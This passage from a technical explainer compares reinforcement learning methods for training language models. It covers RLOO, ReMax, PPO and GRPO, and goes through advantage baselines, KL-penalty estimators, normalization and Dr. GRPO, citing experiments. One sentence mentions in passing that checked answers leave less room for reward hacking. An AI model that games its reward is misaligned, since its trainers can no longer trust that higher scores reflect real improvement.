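Now suppose the moving average is 0.6. The same four responses would get advantages of 0.4, −0.6, −0.6 and −0.6. On an easy prompt with four correct answers, all four would get 0.4, although none of them was better than the model's usual answer to that prompt. RLOO would give them zero. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of rewards within a prompt and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the average reward across prompts, the mean squared advantage is $\sigma^2 + \tau^2$ with a global average and $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2/(K-1)$ with RLOO. With four responses, RLOO is less noisy whenever $\tau^2$ is more than a third of $\sigma^2$. Differences between prompts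 can be large. Li and colleagues saw rewards from −14.25 to 7.25 in a single batch, and they attribute REINFORCE's instability to this kind of variation.

With two responses, the RLOO estimate reduces to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\big).$$

The update raises the better response and lowers the worse one, in proportion to the gap in reward.

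Ahmadian and colleagues took the estimator from *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019). Kool and colleagues trained a network to find short routes through 20 points, a version of the travelling salesman problem. By comparing several samples for the same problem, they reached the same performance with less data. *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2020) credits the baseline to a 2016 paper by Mnih and Rezende.

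ReMax uses a different baseline. For each prompt, it samples one response and generates another greedily, always taking the most probable token. The advantage is the sampled response's reward minus the greedy response's reward. The greedy response depends only on the prompt and the current model, so subtracting its reward also keeps the gradient unbiased. Some baseline seems necessary. When Li and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model using REINFORCE without a baseline, its gradients were far larger than ReMax's and its reward stayed lower.

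ReMax trains on the sampled response and uses the greedy one only for comparison. Each step therefore takes two generations and one training update, whereas PPO takes one generation and two updates, one for the policy and one for the critic. ReMax saves time as long as training on a response takes longer than generating it, as it did in Li and colleagues' runs with a 7-billion-parameter model. The critic and the data structures used to train it had taken up 46% of the accelerators' memory, and without them an epoch took 1.8 hours instead of 2.9. RLOO does more generation but trains on every response it generates.

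### Where the gain over PPO came from

Ahmadian and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on TL;DR (the Reddit posts from OpenAI's summarization work) and on HH (Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues). They also trained Llama-7B on HH. GPT-4 then compared 1,000 test responses with the reference answers in each dataset, which were human-written summaries for TL;DR and the preferred replies for HH.

Besides PPO, REINFORCE and RLOO, the experiments included a method labeled "vanilla policy gradient", which keeps PPO's critic but uses it only as a baseline, with $\lambda = 1$ and no clipping. They also included direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a reward model or sampling. The last column gives the Llama models' average response length in tokens.

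| Method | Critic | TL;DR | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | As baseline only | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39.1 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | No | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| RLOO, 2 responses | No | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 58.6 |
| RLOO, 4 responses | No | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 |
| DPO | No | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 | 104.4 |

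RLOO with four responses beats PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points, but these margins combine several changes. Switching from PPO to vanilla policy gradient, with the critic kept, adds 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points. Replacing the critic with a moving average adds only 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points, about a tenth of the total gain or less, and with 1,000 test responses these differences could be chance. The remaining 7.2, 5.8 and 8.8 points come from sampling four responses per prompt.

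A separate test suggests that bootstrapping was the main problem in the first step. Ahmadian and colleagues trained Llama on HH with four values of $\lambda$, and the reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ went from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Lower values made the update rely more on the critic's own later predictions. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and turning it off did no harm and may have helped slightly. It had little effect partly because they took only two gradient steps on each batch, and clipping can't affect the first.

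These results show that bootstrapping from this critic hurt, but not that the critic was a good one. A useful critic should at least learn that some prompts earn higher rewards than others, so it should beat a single average over all prompts. This one didn't, even though the RLOO results suggest that a prompt-specific baseline helps. The comparison is imperfect because REINFORCE also applied the total KL penalty to every token, while vanilla policy gradient counted only the penalty from each token onward.

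Part of RLOO's gain may come from learning from more responses in the same number of steps. A comparison with RAFT, which samples several responses and fine-tunes on the best one, controls for this because both methods generate the same number of responses. RLOO, however, also learns from the worse ones. Averaged over the three settings, RLOO's win rate was 61.3% and RAFT's was 56.1% with two responses per prompt, and 61.9% and 59.5% with four. So comparing responses to the same prompt helps beyond the benefit of extra samples, most clearly when there are few of them.

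### Was the PPO any good?

The PPO-trained Llama model wrote very short answers. Asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, it replied, "Stretching too hard can cause muscle soreness or injury." The RLOO model also explained the strain and inflammation and recommended stretching gradually. GPT-4 was instructed to pick the more helpful response, and among the reinforcement learning methods in the table, those with longer answers had higher win rates. Length doesn't fully explain the results, since DPO's answers were by far the longest and did slightly worse than RLOO's. But a chat model that stops after 16 tokens suggests that the training run went wrong, perhaps because of its settings.

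The search for good settings was narrow. Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO, then used $10^{-6}$ for everything. This was the lowest value they tried for either method, so a lower one might have suited PPO better. They list no search over the critic's settings.

Other groups got much more out of PPO on similar tasks:

- Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained Llama-2-7B on HH and also had GPT-4 compare its answers with the preferred replies. PPO won 57%, tied 21% and lost 22%. DPO's results were close to that, with 55% wins. In Ahmadian and colleagues' Llama experiment, DPO did about as well, at 61.9%, but PPO won only 32.0%.
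- Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the two methods on five preference datasets with a 13-billion-parameter model. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average over a broad set of benchmarks, and on HH the two were practically tied, at 57.9 and 57.8. The choice of dataset mattered more than the algorithm, since PPO's averages ranged from 55.9 to 62.2 depending on the data.
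- Huang and colleagues' PPO win rate of almost 80% against human summaries also came from Pythia-6.9B and the Reddit data. It is about as good as RLOO's 77.9%, though with a different judge the numbers are not strictly comparable.

Xu and colleagues also measured how much PPO depends on its settings. On HH, untuned PPO already scored 0.706 with an independent reward model, well above DPO's 0.611, and tuning only raised it to 0.718. Tuning mattered much more for programming. Before reinforcement learning, their 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems in the APPS benchmark when allowed five attempts per problem. Untuned PPO reduced this to 18.0%. Normalizing the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, adding larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and adding a reference model that slowly follows the policy raised it to 44.4%. None of these changes concerns the critic, but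 a researcher who had tried only untuned PPO could easily have blamed the critic for the poor result.

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Ivison and colleagues trained a model with REINFORCE or RLOO, so their results show that PPO can work well but not how much the critic contributed. Comparisons between a working PPO and a method without a critic are more direct evidence. In Li and colleagues' experiment on HH, PPO's responses beat those of the fine-tuned starting model 78.3% of the time, and ReMax's did so 81.4% of the time. With 805 test prompts, a gap of 3.1 points could be chance. Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024), which announced an open implementation of RLOO, describes RLOO's win rates only as competitive with PPO's. The gains in efficiency were much clearer. RLOO used 50–70% less memory than PPO and trained twice as fast with 1-billion-parameter models and up to three times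 as fast with 6.9-billion-parameter ones. On this evidence, removing the critic from RLHF reduced memory use and training time with no visible loss of quality, and the large gains in win rate were mostly gains over a weak PPO.

### Does backpropagation do the critic's job?

Training may work without a critic because the noise is tolerable. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) proposes another explanation, that backpropagation already supplies some of the information a critic would. If text were continuous, a small change to the model's internal state at one position would smoothly change everything after it, including the reward. Backpropagation could then compute how the final reward responds to each earlier state. On average, this response is the slope of the value function that a critic tries to learn. In a real model, the chain breaks wherever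 the model samples a discrete token, but gradients can still flow from later positions to earlier ones through attention, which lets each position draw on the text before it. The proposed bound on what is lost is proportional to $\sqrt{H/\log|V|}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, so little should be lost when the model is nearly certain of its next token.

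The mathematics is exact only for the continuous version, and it is doubtful that the result applies to real models. In ordinary training, the gradient that flows back through attention is that of the sampled tokens' log-probabilities, multiplied by the advantage. It measures how an earlier state affected the probability of those tokens, but not whether the tokens helped earn the reward. Supervised fine-tuning produces gradients along the same paths without using a reward.

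The experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because no run included a critic for comparison. The researchers took 20 pretraining checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model and trained each to copy a label, A, B, C or D, from the prompt. Their formula's predictions of which checkpoints would improve most had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the actual gains. But the answer is a single label, so there is hardly any credit to distribute among tokens. The reward was also differentiable, unlike a test result or a human preference, because it was the probability of the right label. The researchers themselves call the setup partly toy-like.

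### Short responses, fresh data and graded rewards

It was easier to do without a critic in these RLHF experiments partly because the responses were short, mostly under about 100 tokens. The gradient terms of different tokens are uncorrelated, so the mean squared gradient of a response's log-probability grows in proportion to its length. If tokens are otherwise alike, it is 100 times as large for a response of 6,000 tokens as for one of 60. A critic that can tell good steps from bad ones also has more room to help in long responses. Ahmadian and colleagues note that they did not test tasks with intermediate rewards.

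The data was also nearly on-policy, with two gradient steps per batch. Clipping was unnecessary under these conditions, but this result doesn't establish whether it is necessary in long reasoning runs on older data.

Finally, a learned reward model gives nearly every response a different score, so two responses to a prompt are enough for a usable comparison. A verifiable reward often has only two values, right or wrong. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, two responses get the same reward in 82% of cases, and the prompt then contributes nothing to RLOO's gradient. With four responses this happens 66% of the time, and with 16 it happens 19% of the time. Training without a critic on hard problems therefore requires more responses per prompt, and more of the compute goes into generating text.

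*Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) still used RLOO for reasoning work, training models that write a chain of thought before their answer. Lambert points out that RLOO's advantage estimates could also be used in PPO's clipped objective, which would keep PPO's protection against large updates without a critic.

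## What did GRPO change, and why did it replace PPO?

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) combines PPO's clipped objective with a baseline much like RLOO's. Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024 and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model at DeepSeek. They wanted to avoid the memory and compute that a critic requires. They also thought it would be hard to train a critic to be accurate at every token when only the last token earns a reward. They added that comparing responses within a group suits reward models, which are trained on comparisons between responses to the same question.

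### The objective

GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses, $y_1, \dots, y_G$, to the same prompt from $\pi_{\text{old}}$. A reward model or a program gives each response a score $R_i$. The advantage of a response is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

Every token in response $i$ gets this same advantage. The algorithm then takes one or more gradient steps to maximize

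$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\underset{\text{responses } i}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \ \underset{\text{tokens } t \text{ of } y_i}{\mathrm{mean}}\big(L^{\text{CLIP}}_{i,t} - \beta\, k_{i,t}\big)\Big].$$

Here $L^{\text{CLIP}}_{i,t}$ is PPO's clipped term, the minimum inside its objective, for token $t$ of response $i$. It uses that token's own importance ratio and the advantage $\hat{A}_i$. The inner mean divides by the response's length $|y_i|$, and the outer one by the group size $G$. The term $k_{i,t}$ estimates the KL divergence from the reference model at that token. PPO for RLHF subtracts its KL penalty from the reward, so the penalty becomes part of the advantage. GRPO subtracts the penalty directly in the objective, so its advantage depends only on the scores.

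*DeepSeek-R1* gives a slightly different objective, with one ratio for the whole response and no division by the response's length. Implemented as written, it would be a different algorithm, because a whole-response ratio is the product of thousands of per-token ratios. Later papers on GRPO generally use the per-token form.

Shao and colleagues also tried a version of GRPO in which a reward model scores each reasoning step. It normalizes the step scores across the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores of all steps that end at or after that token. Different tokens then get different credit without a critic, but this requires a reward model trained to judge single steps.

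### What DeepSeekMath measured

Shao and colleagues started with a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning on mathematics. For reinforcement learning, they used about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They sampled 64 responses per question, each with at most 1,024 tokens, and set $\beta$ to 0.04. A learned reward model scored the responses. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark, although the training questions were in English.

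Shao and colleagues report no PPO run of their own, so we can't tell from these gains whether GRPO is better than PPO. They did compare GRPO with simpler methods on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. One was online rejection sampling fine-tuning, which samples responses from the current model and trains on the correct ones with equal weight. GRPO did better, and GRPO with step-by-step scores did better still. Unlike online rejection sampling, GRPO both lowered the probability of bad responses and used graded scores from a reward model instead of a plain check of the answer, so we can't separate their effects in this comparison.

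DeepSeekMath also updated its 7-billion-parameter policy only once per batch, so clipping had almost no effect. Its algorithm was in effect REINFORCE with a normalized group baseline, an average over each response's length and a KL term.

### How close is GRPO to RLOO?

As the earlier four-response example showed, subtracting the whole group's mean gives RLOO's advantages times a constant. If $m_i$ is the mean reward of the other $G-1$ responses, the group mean is $(R_i + (G-1)\,m_i)/G$, and

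$$R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G) = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - m_i).$$

The factor is 63/64 for the groups in DeepSeekMath, and the Adam optimizer, which rescales gradients by their recent size, largely cancels it anyway. For the same example, dividing by the standard deviation then gives the last column below:

| Response | Reward | RLOO | Group mean subtracted | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1.00 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
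| B, C, D | 0 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The standard deviation here is 0.433. Code that computes it with $G-1$ in the denominator gets 0.5, and advantages of 1.5 and −0.5.

Dividing by the standard deviation does change the algorithm, because the standard deviation varies between prompts and so affects how much each prompt counts. GRPO also divides by the length of each response, clips when there is more than one update per batch, and puts the KL penalty in a different place. In *Recent reasoning research*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter, Lambert shows the advantage code for GRPO and RLOO side by side, with one or two lines for each. He concludes that GRPO is not a special algorithm and that decisions about batching and infrastructure often matter more than these details.

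### The KL estimator and its gradient

Moving the KL penalty into the loss looks like a matter of bookkeeping, but it changed what the penalty does. Write $r$ for a token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current policy. The plain estimate of the divergence, known as $k_1$, is $-\log r$. GRPO uses another, known as $k_3$:

$$k_3 = r - 1 - \log r.$$

Over tokens sampled from the policy, $r$ averages one, so the extra term $r - 1$ in $k_3$ averages zero, and $k_1$ and $k_3$ have the same mean. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. The true divergence is 0.144. Depending on which token the policy samples, $k_1$ is 0.693 or −0.405, while $k_3$ is 0.193 or 0.095. $k_3$ is less noisy here, and it can never be negative.

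A good estimate of the divergence can still have the wrong gradient. The policy affects the divergence through both the log-ratio and the choice of sampled tokens, but differentiating $k_3$ accounts only for the log-ratio. In GRPO, the penalty multiplies the gradient of a token's log-probability by $\beta(r-1)$ instead of $\beta \log r$, the correct multiplier for the divergence at that token.

| Token's probability under the policy, relative to the reference | Correct: $\log r$ | GRPO: $r - 1$ |
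|---|---|---|
| 100 times as high | −4.61 | −0.99 |
| 2 times as high | −0.69 | −0.50 |
| 1.1 times as high | −0.095 | −0.091 |
| Half as high | +0.69 | +1.00 |
| 1/100 as high | +4.61 | +99 |

The two agree closely while the models are similar. Once the models differ, GRPO's penalty pushes back only weakly on a token that has become far more likely than under the reference model, and very strongly on the rare sampled token that has become far less likely.

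*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that for a single choice, the average gradient of $k_3$ is that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, the divergence with the two models swapped. The average pull toward the reference model comes entirely from the $r - 1$ term, which was added to reduce noise, because the log-ratio alone has an average gradient of zero. Tang and Munos regard this effect as incidental and the implementation as a bug. In responses with many tokens, each token also affects the divergence at every later position. A penalty in the reward can account for this, but GRPO's loss includes only the divergence at the token itself.

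A separate error appears when the data is off-policy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, a paper later published at ICLR 2026, point out that GRPO samples its tokens from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ while the divergence is an average over the current policy. The reward term contains the importance ratio to correct for this, but the KL term does not. They propose multiplying $k_3$ by the same ratio. The gradient of the product is

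$$\nabla_\theta(\rho\, k_3) = \rho\,(k_3 + 1 - r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = -\rho \log r\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta,$$

which is the correct gradient for each token. The factor therefore also repairs the error that Tang and Munos describe. It does so even on the first update, when $\rho$ equals one, because the gradient of $\rho$ is not zero. The full method of Zhang and colleagues beat DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, by up to 6 percentage points on AIME problems. But it also used a different form of clipping and regular updates of the reference model, so the 6 points don't measure the value of the KL correction.

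How much the wrong gradient matters seems to depend on how strong the penalty is and how far the policy moves. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH problems with $\beta = 0.001$, and GRPO's gradient and the correct one reached about the same reward at the same divergence. They then trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so the two started far apart. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while GRPO's made little progress.

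Shah and colleagues compared $k_1$ in the reward with $k_3$ in the loss, using a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.05$. For Qwen2.5-7B, putting $k_1$ in the reward improved scores by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training domain. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. R1's coefficient was 50 times smaller, and its reference model moved along with the policy, so the error probably made little difference in R1.

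*What Broke & Why* (2026), a review of training practice, finds the biased version in nearly every GRPO implementation. It recommends moving the penalty back into the reward, where PPO had it, until software libraries adopt the corrected form.

DeepSeek had a reason for taking the KL penalty out of the reward, though. When the penalty is in the reward, PPO penalizes the total divergence over a response, so longer responses tend to be penalized more. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that this may keep responses from growing longer, which would be a serious drawback for a model that learns to reason at length, but it includes no experiment that isolates the effect.

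### Why many recipes dropped the KL term

Many developers of reasoning models avoided the choice of estimator by removing the penalty. When answers are checked, there is less reward hacking for the penalty to prevent. Reasoning also requires larger changes to the model, since a base model that writes short solutions may have to learn to write thousands of tokens and check its own work. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) still gives this reason for leaving the penalty out of its main method. Without the penalty, developers also no longer have to store or run the reference model.

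Some evidence supports the choice. According to the Interconnects post, Open-Reasoner-Zero, an early open replication of R1-style training, got its best stability and final performance without any kind of KL penalty, and DAPO also dropped it. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, smaller KL coefficients gave higher scores in both stable configurations.

The penalty can still help when the data is old. Shah and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on number puzzles while generation lagged well behind training. Runs without a penalty became unstable, and adding either $k_1$ to the reward or $k_3$ to the loss, with a coefficient of only 0.005, stabilized them. The researchers note that regularly resetting the reference policy can close the performance gap between runs with and without the penalty. Lambert thinks a penalty may also still be useful for models that have already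 gone through instruction tuning, because they have less to learn and more to lose.

### Why GRPO spread after R1

GRPO was almost a year old when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. By that spring, Lambert was calling GRPO the most popular algorithm, but noted that many leading labs used something else. Several things changed at about the same time, and only some of them involved the algorithm.

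GRPO did save memory by removing the critic, one of PPO's four networks. Checking answers with a program removes the reward model, and dropping the KL term removes the reference model, which leaves only the policy, but PPO can make those last two savings too. Removing the critic matters most at R1's scale. R1 was trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. A critic of the same size would need about 1.3 terabytes for its weights and 5.4 terabytes for Adam's running averages, by the arithmetic used earlier for a 7-billion-parameter network.

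GRPO is also simpler to set up than PPO, because it has no critic to initialize and no $\lambda$ to choose. In the supplement to the Nature version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek compared the two algorithms by training DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite on MATH. The model has 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active for each token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with $\lambda = 0.95$, the default in most open implementations, but came close with $\lambda = 1$.

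This result comes from a single model on a single task, but it fits Ahmadian and colleagues' earlier finding that lower values of $\lambda$ also did worse on short responses. DeepSeek argues that predicting the final reward from a partial response is especially hard with reasoning models, which often revise or contradict what they wrote earlier. Its case for GRPO is that PPO can match it only with extra tuning and a second large network.

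Other early results did not consistently favor GRPO either. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replications, describes one project, Logic-RL, in which PPO with $\lambda = 1$ clearly beat GRPO, though only on logic puzzles. Another project, Light-R1, reported large gains from using GRPO on a 14-billion-parameter model already trained on R1's outputs. The evidence in early 2025 did not justify choosing GRPO on the grounds that it produced better models.

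Verifiable rewards made group sampling more attractive. A group of 16 or 64 responses is useful only if all of them are easy to score, and comparing a final answer with the known solution takes almost no compute. Easy scoring helps PPO too, but it removes much of the need to limit the number of responses, and that need had been an argument for having a critic.

A strong base model was just as important. At R1-Zero's initial success rate of 15.6% on AIME, a group of 16 responses contains at least one correct one 93% of the time. At a success rate of 1%, this falls to 15%, and most groups provide no training signal. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the base model had seen a large amount of reasoning text in pretraining, which let it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select. Some web pages in the pretraining data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

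DeepSeekMath had already found signs of the same dependence. GRPO improved the accuracy of a majority vote among several answers, but not the chance that at least one of them was correct. Shao and colleagues took this to mean that training made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. None of this is specific to GRPO, so R1's high scores are weak evidence for the algorithm itself.

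These factors don't explain why developers chose GRPO over RLOO, which had the same memory savings, equally short code and an open implementation since 2024. The most likely reason is R1's prestige. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes researchers as inspired by a model that learned largely by trial and error and might match OpenAI's at a reported fraction of the cost. People who wanted to reproduce that result naturally started with its published recipe.

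Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model released on the same day as R1, was also trained without a critic and used a baseline similar in spirit to GRPO's. By Lambert's account in Interconnects, its report was more detailed than R1's. But the model was not quite as good, and its weights were not public. It had far less impact, and later work modified GRPO rather than Kimi's algorithm, a variant of policy mirror descent.

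## Does it matter how advantages are normalized and losses averaged?

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, which changes the weight of each prompt, and by the length of each response, which changes the weight of each response. In experiments on mathematics, changing these weights has usually had little effect on accuracy. It has a clearer effect on the length of wrong answers. When a task's outcome is partly random, dividing by the standard deviation can make a model learn the wrong probabilities.

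### Weights on prompts

Suppose the model answers a prompt eight times and gets a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. If $k$ answers are right, the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sqrt{k(8-k)}/8$. The table shows the factor by which the advantages grow when divided by this standard deviation, and the sum of their absolute values before and after the division.

| Right answers | Multiplier | Total before | Total after |
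|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 3.02 | 1.75 | 5.29 |
| 2 or 6 | 2.31 | 3.00 | 6.93 |
| 3 or 5 | 2.07 | 3.75 | 7.75 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 |

Very hard and very easy prompts get the largest multiplier, but a prompt that the model solves half the time still has the most weight. It has 1.5 times the weight of a prompt with one right answer, compared with 2.3 times without the division. The multiplier can be larger in larger groups, and is about 8 when one answer among 64 is right.

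Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out which objective this weighting maximizes when answers are simply right or wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly. In the idealized case of a very large group, GRPO's expected update is

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\; 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}.$$

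So plain REINFORCE maximizes the average of $p$ over the prompts, and GRPO maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Raising $p$ from 1% to 2% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 51% under REINFORCE's objective, and about four times as much under GRPO's. Training only on correct responses roughly maximizes $\log p$, which makes the first improvement worth 35 times as much as the second.

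All three functions rise with $p$, so maximizing any of them for a single prompt means maximizing $p$. They differ only in how they weight gains on one prompt against gains on another during training. Davis and Recht compare choosing between GRPO and REINFORCE to choosing between two standard loss functions for classification, and they see no reason to prefer any of these transformations to $p$ itself.

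*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues in favor of dividing by the standard deviation. It shows that in a simplified model, the variance of a prompt's rewards limits the curvature of its objective, meaning how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. Low variance therefore makes larger steps safe, and dividing by a small standard deviation produces them. The paper proves a better convergence bound for GRPO than for REINFORCE if the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. A prompt that the model solves 20% or 80% of the time has a standard deviation of 0.4. The proof assumes that each prompt has exactly one correct response and that the gradients of different prompts do not interfere. In experiments on GSM8K and MATH, GRPO's normalization beat both no normalization and a batch-wide version at 1.5 billion parameters.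 At 7 billion, the three were statistically indistinguishable.

### Weights on responses

Suppose a group contains two right answers, one short and one long, each with an advantage of 1, and two wrong answers, also one short and one long, each with an advantage of −1. The table shows the weight of a single token, in units of 0.0001, when the algorithm averages within each response first and when it averages once over all 2,200 tokens.

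| Response | Within each response first | All tokens at once |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +25 | +4.5 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +2.5 | +4.5 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −25 | −4.5 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −2.5 | −4.5 |

With GRPO's averaging, each token of the long wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty that each token of the short one gets. By the derivation of REINFORCE run backwards, multiplying the gradient of a response's log-probability by $(R-b)/|y|$, with $b$ held fixed, gives on average the gradient of the expected value of $(R-b)/|y|$. GRPO in effect trains the model on that modified reward. With $b = 0.5$, a right answer gets 0.005 at 100 tokens and 0.0005 at 1,000, while a wrong answer gets −0.005 at 100 tokens and −0.0005 at 1,000. The modified reward is therefore highest for short right answers, and among wrong answers it is higher for longer ones.

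If right and wrong answers are equally long, these two pressures cancel out in the average length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this balance to explain why the bias has no large effect on GRPO, and finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses. But the average can hide a change in the length of wrong answers alone, since a model may learn to write more on problems it is likely to fail.

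### Dr. GRPO

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) called the two effects difficulty bias and length bias and proposed removing both divisions. Its algorithm, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the group mean, sums the token losses and divides by a constant such as the maximum response length. Its advantages equal RLOO's up to a constant factor, so Dr. GRPO amounts to RLOO with PPO's clipped objective.

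When the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model was trained on MATH questions, its responses grew longer under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, but Dr. GRPO largely prevented this. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave substantially shorter wrong answers, with about the same accuracy. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining showed a similar pattern. The benefit was therefore fewer wasted tokens. With Dr. GRPO, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, or 13 of its 30 problems, but this score also reflects a strong base model and a careful choice of prompt format and training questions.

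Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that the loss formula may explain part of the steady growth in the length of R1-Zero's responses during training, which many people took as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. It is uncertain whether this applies to R1-Zero itself, since the objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length. The length bias is clearer in the replications, even those that used PPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues inspected five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all of them divided by response length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect a habit carried over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and averaging over its tokens is harmless.

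*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found that GRPO's averaging made wrong answers much longer than right ones, using a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. But the length bias does not explain every difference between right and wrong answers. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only the correct responses with training on only the incorrect ones, and found the same trends with and without Dr. GRPO's fix.

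### Normalizing over the whole batch

A less drastic change is to keep a standard deviation but compute it over the batch. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, propose two versions. One samples a single response per prompt, subtracts the batch's mean reward and divides by the batch's standard deviation. The other, for reasoning and tool use, samples a group and proceeds in two steps:

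$$A'_i = R_i - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{group}}(R), \qquad \hat{A}_i = \frac{A'_i - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A')}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(A')}.$$

The second step divides every advantage in the batch by the same number, so no prompt gains weight relative to another. It acts much like a slowly changing learning rate.

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can turn noise into a signal. If seven responses score 0.90 and the eighth scores 0.91, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it were the only right answer. This matters for learned reward models and other graders with noisy scores, but a plain check for correctness can't produce such near-ties. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error in a prompt's gradient that grows in inverse proportion to the variance of its rewards. Hu and colleagues raise a different objection, that the standard deviation of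 a small group can approach zero and make the advantages explode. The multiplier can grow without limit, but no normalized advantage in a group of $G$ responses can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 for a group of eight.

The experiments in *REINFORCE++* show mostly small differences. On a chat benchmark, its single-response version scored 46.7, GRPO with four responses scored 46.8 and RLOO scored 44.6. On competition mathematics with a Python tool, its group version averaged 24.1%, GRPO 22.6% and PPO 21.9%, but the group version also used a different estimator for the KL penalty.

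The most dramatic comparison used only 30 training problems, from AIME 2024. GRPO scored 95% on those problems and 0% on AIME 2025, while REINFORCE++ scored 71% and 2.5%. Since 2.5% is less than one problem in 30, neither model could reliably solve new problems. This run of REINFORCE++ also subtracted the batch mean instead of the group mean, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the standard deviation.

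Other groups have changed the normalization while keeping the rest of the algorithm fixed:

- *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's first reasoning model, compared normalizing over a group, over a minibatch and not at all. Neither scores nor the growth in response length differed significantly. This suggests that the length effect in Dr. GRPO came from dropping the division by length.
- Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, removed the division from a version that used the batch's standard deviation. With hard training problems it made little difference. With easy ones, removing it made training more stable and more effective. Easy problems soon produce almost identical rewards, so the standard deviation becomes very small. If 1% of the answers in a batch are wrong, for example, dividing multiplies the advantages by ten. In a further test, they found that subtracting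 the group mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked better than GRPO's version.
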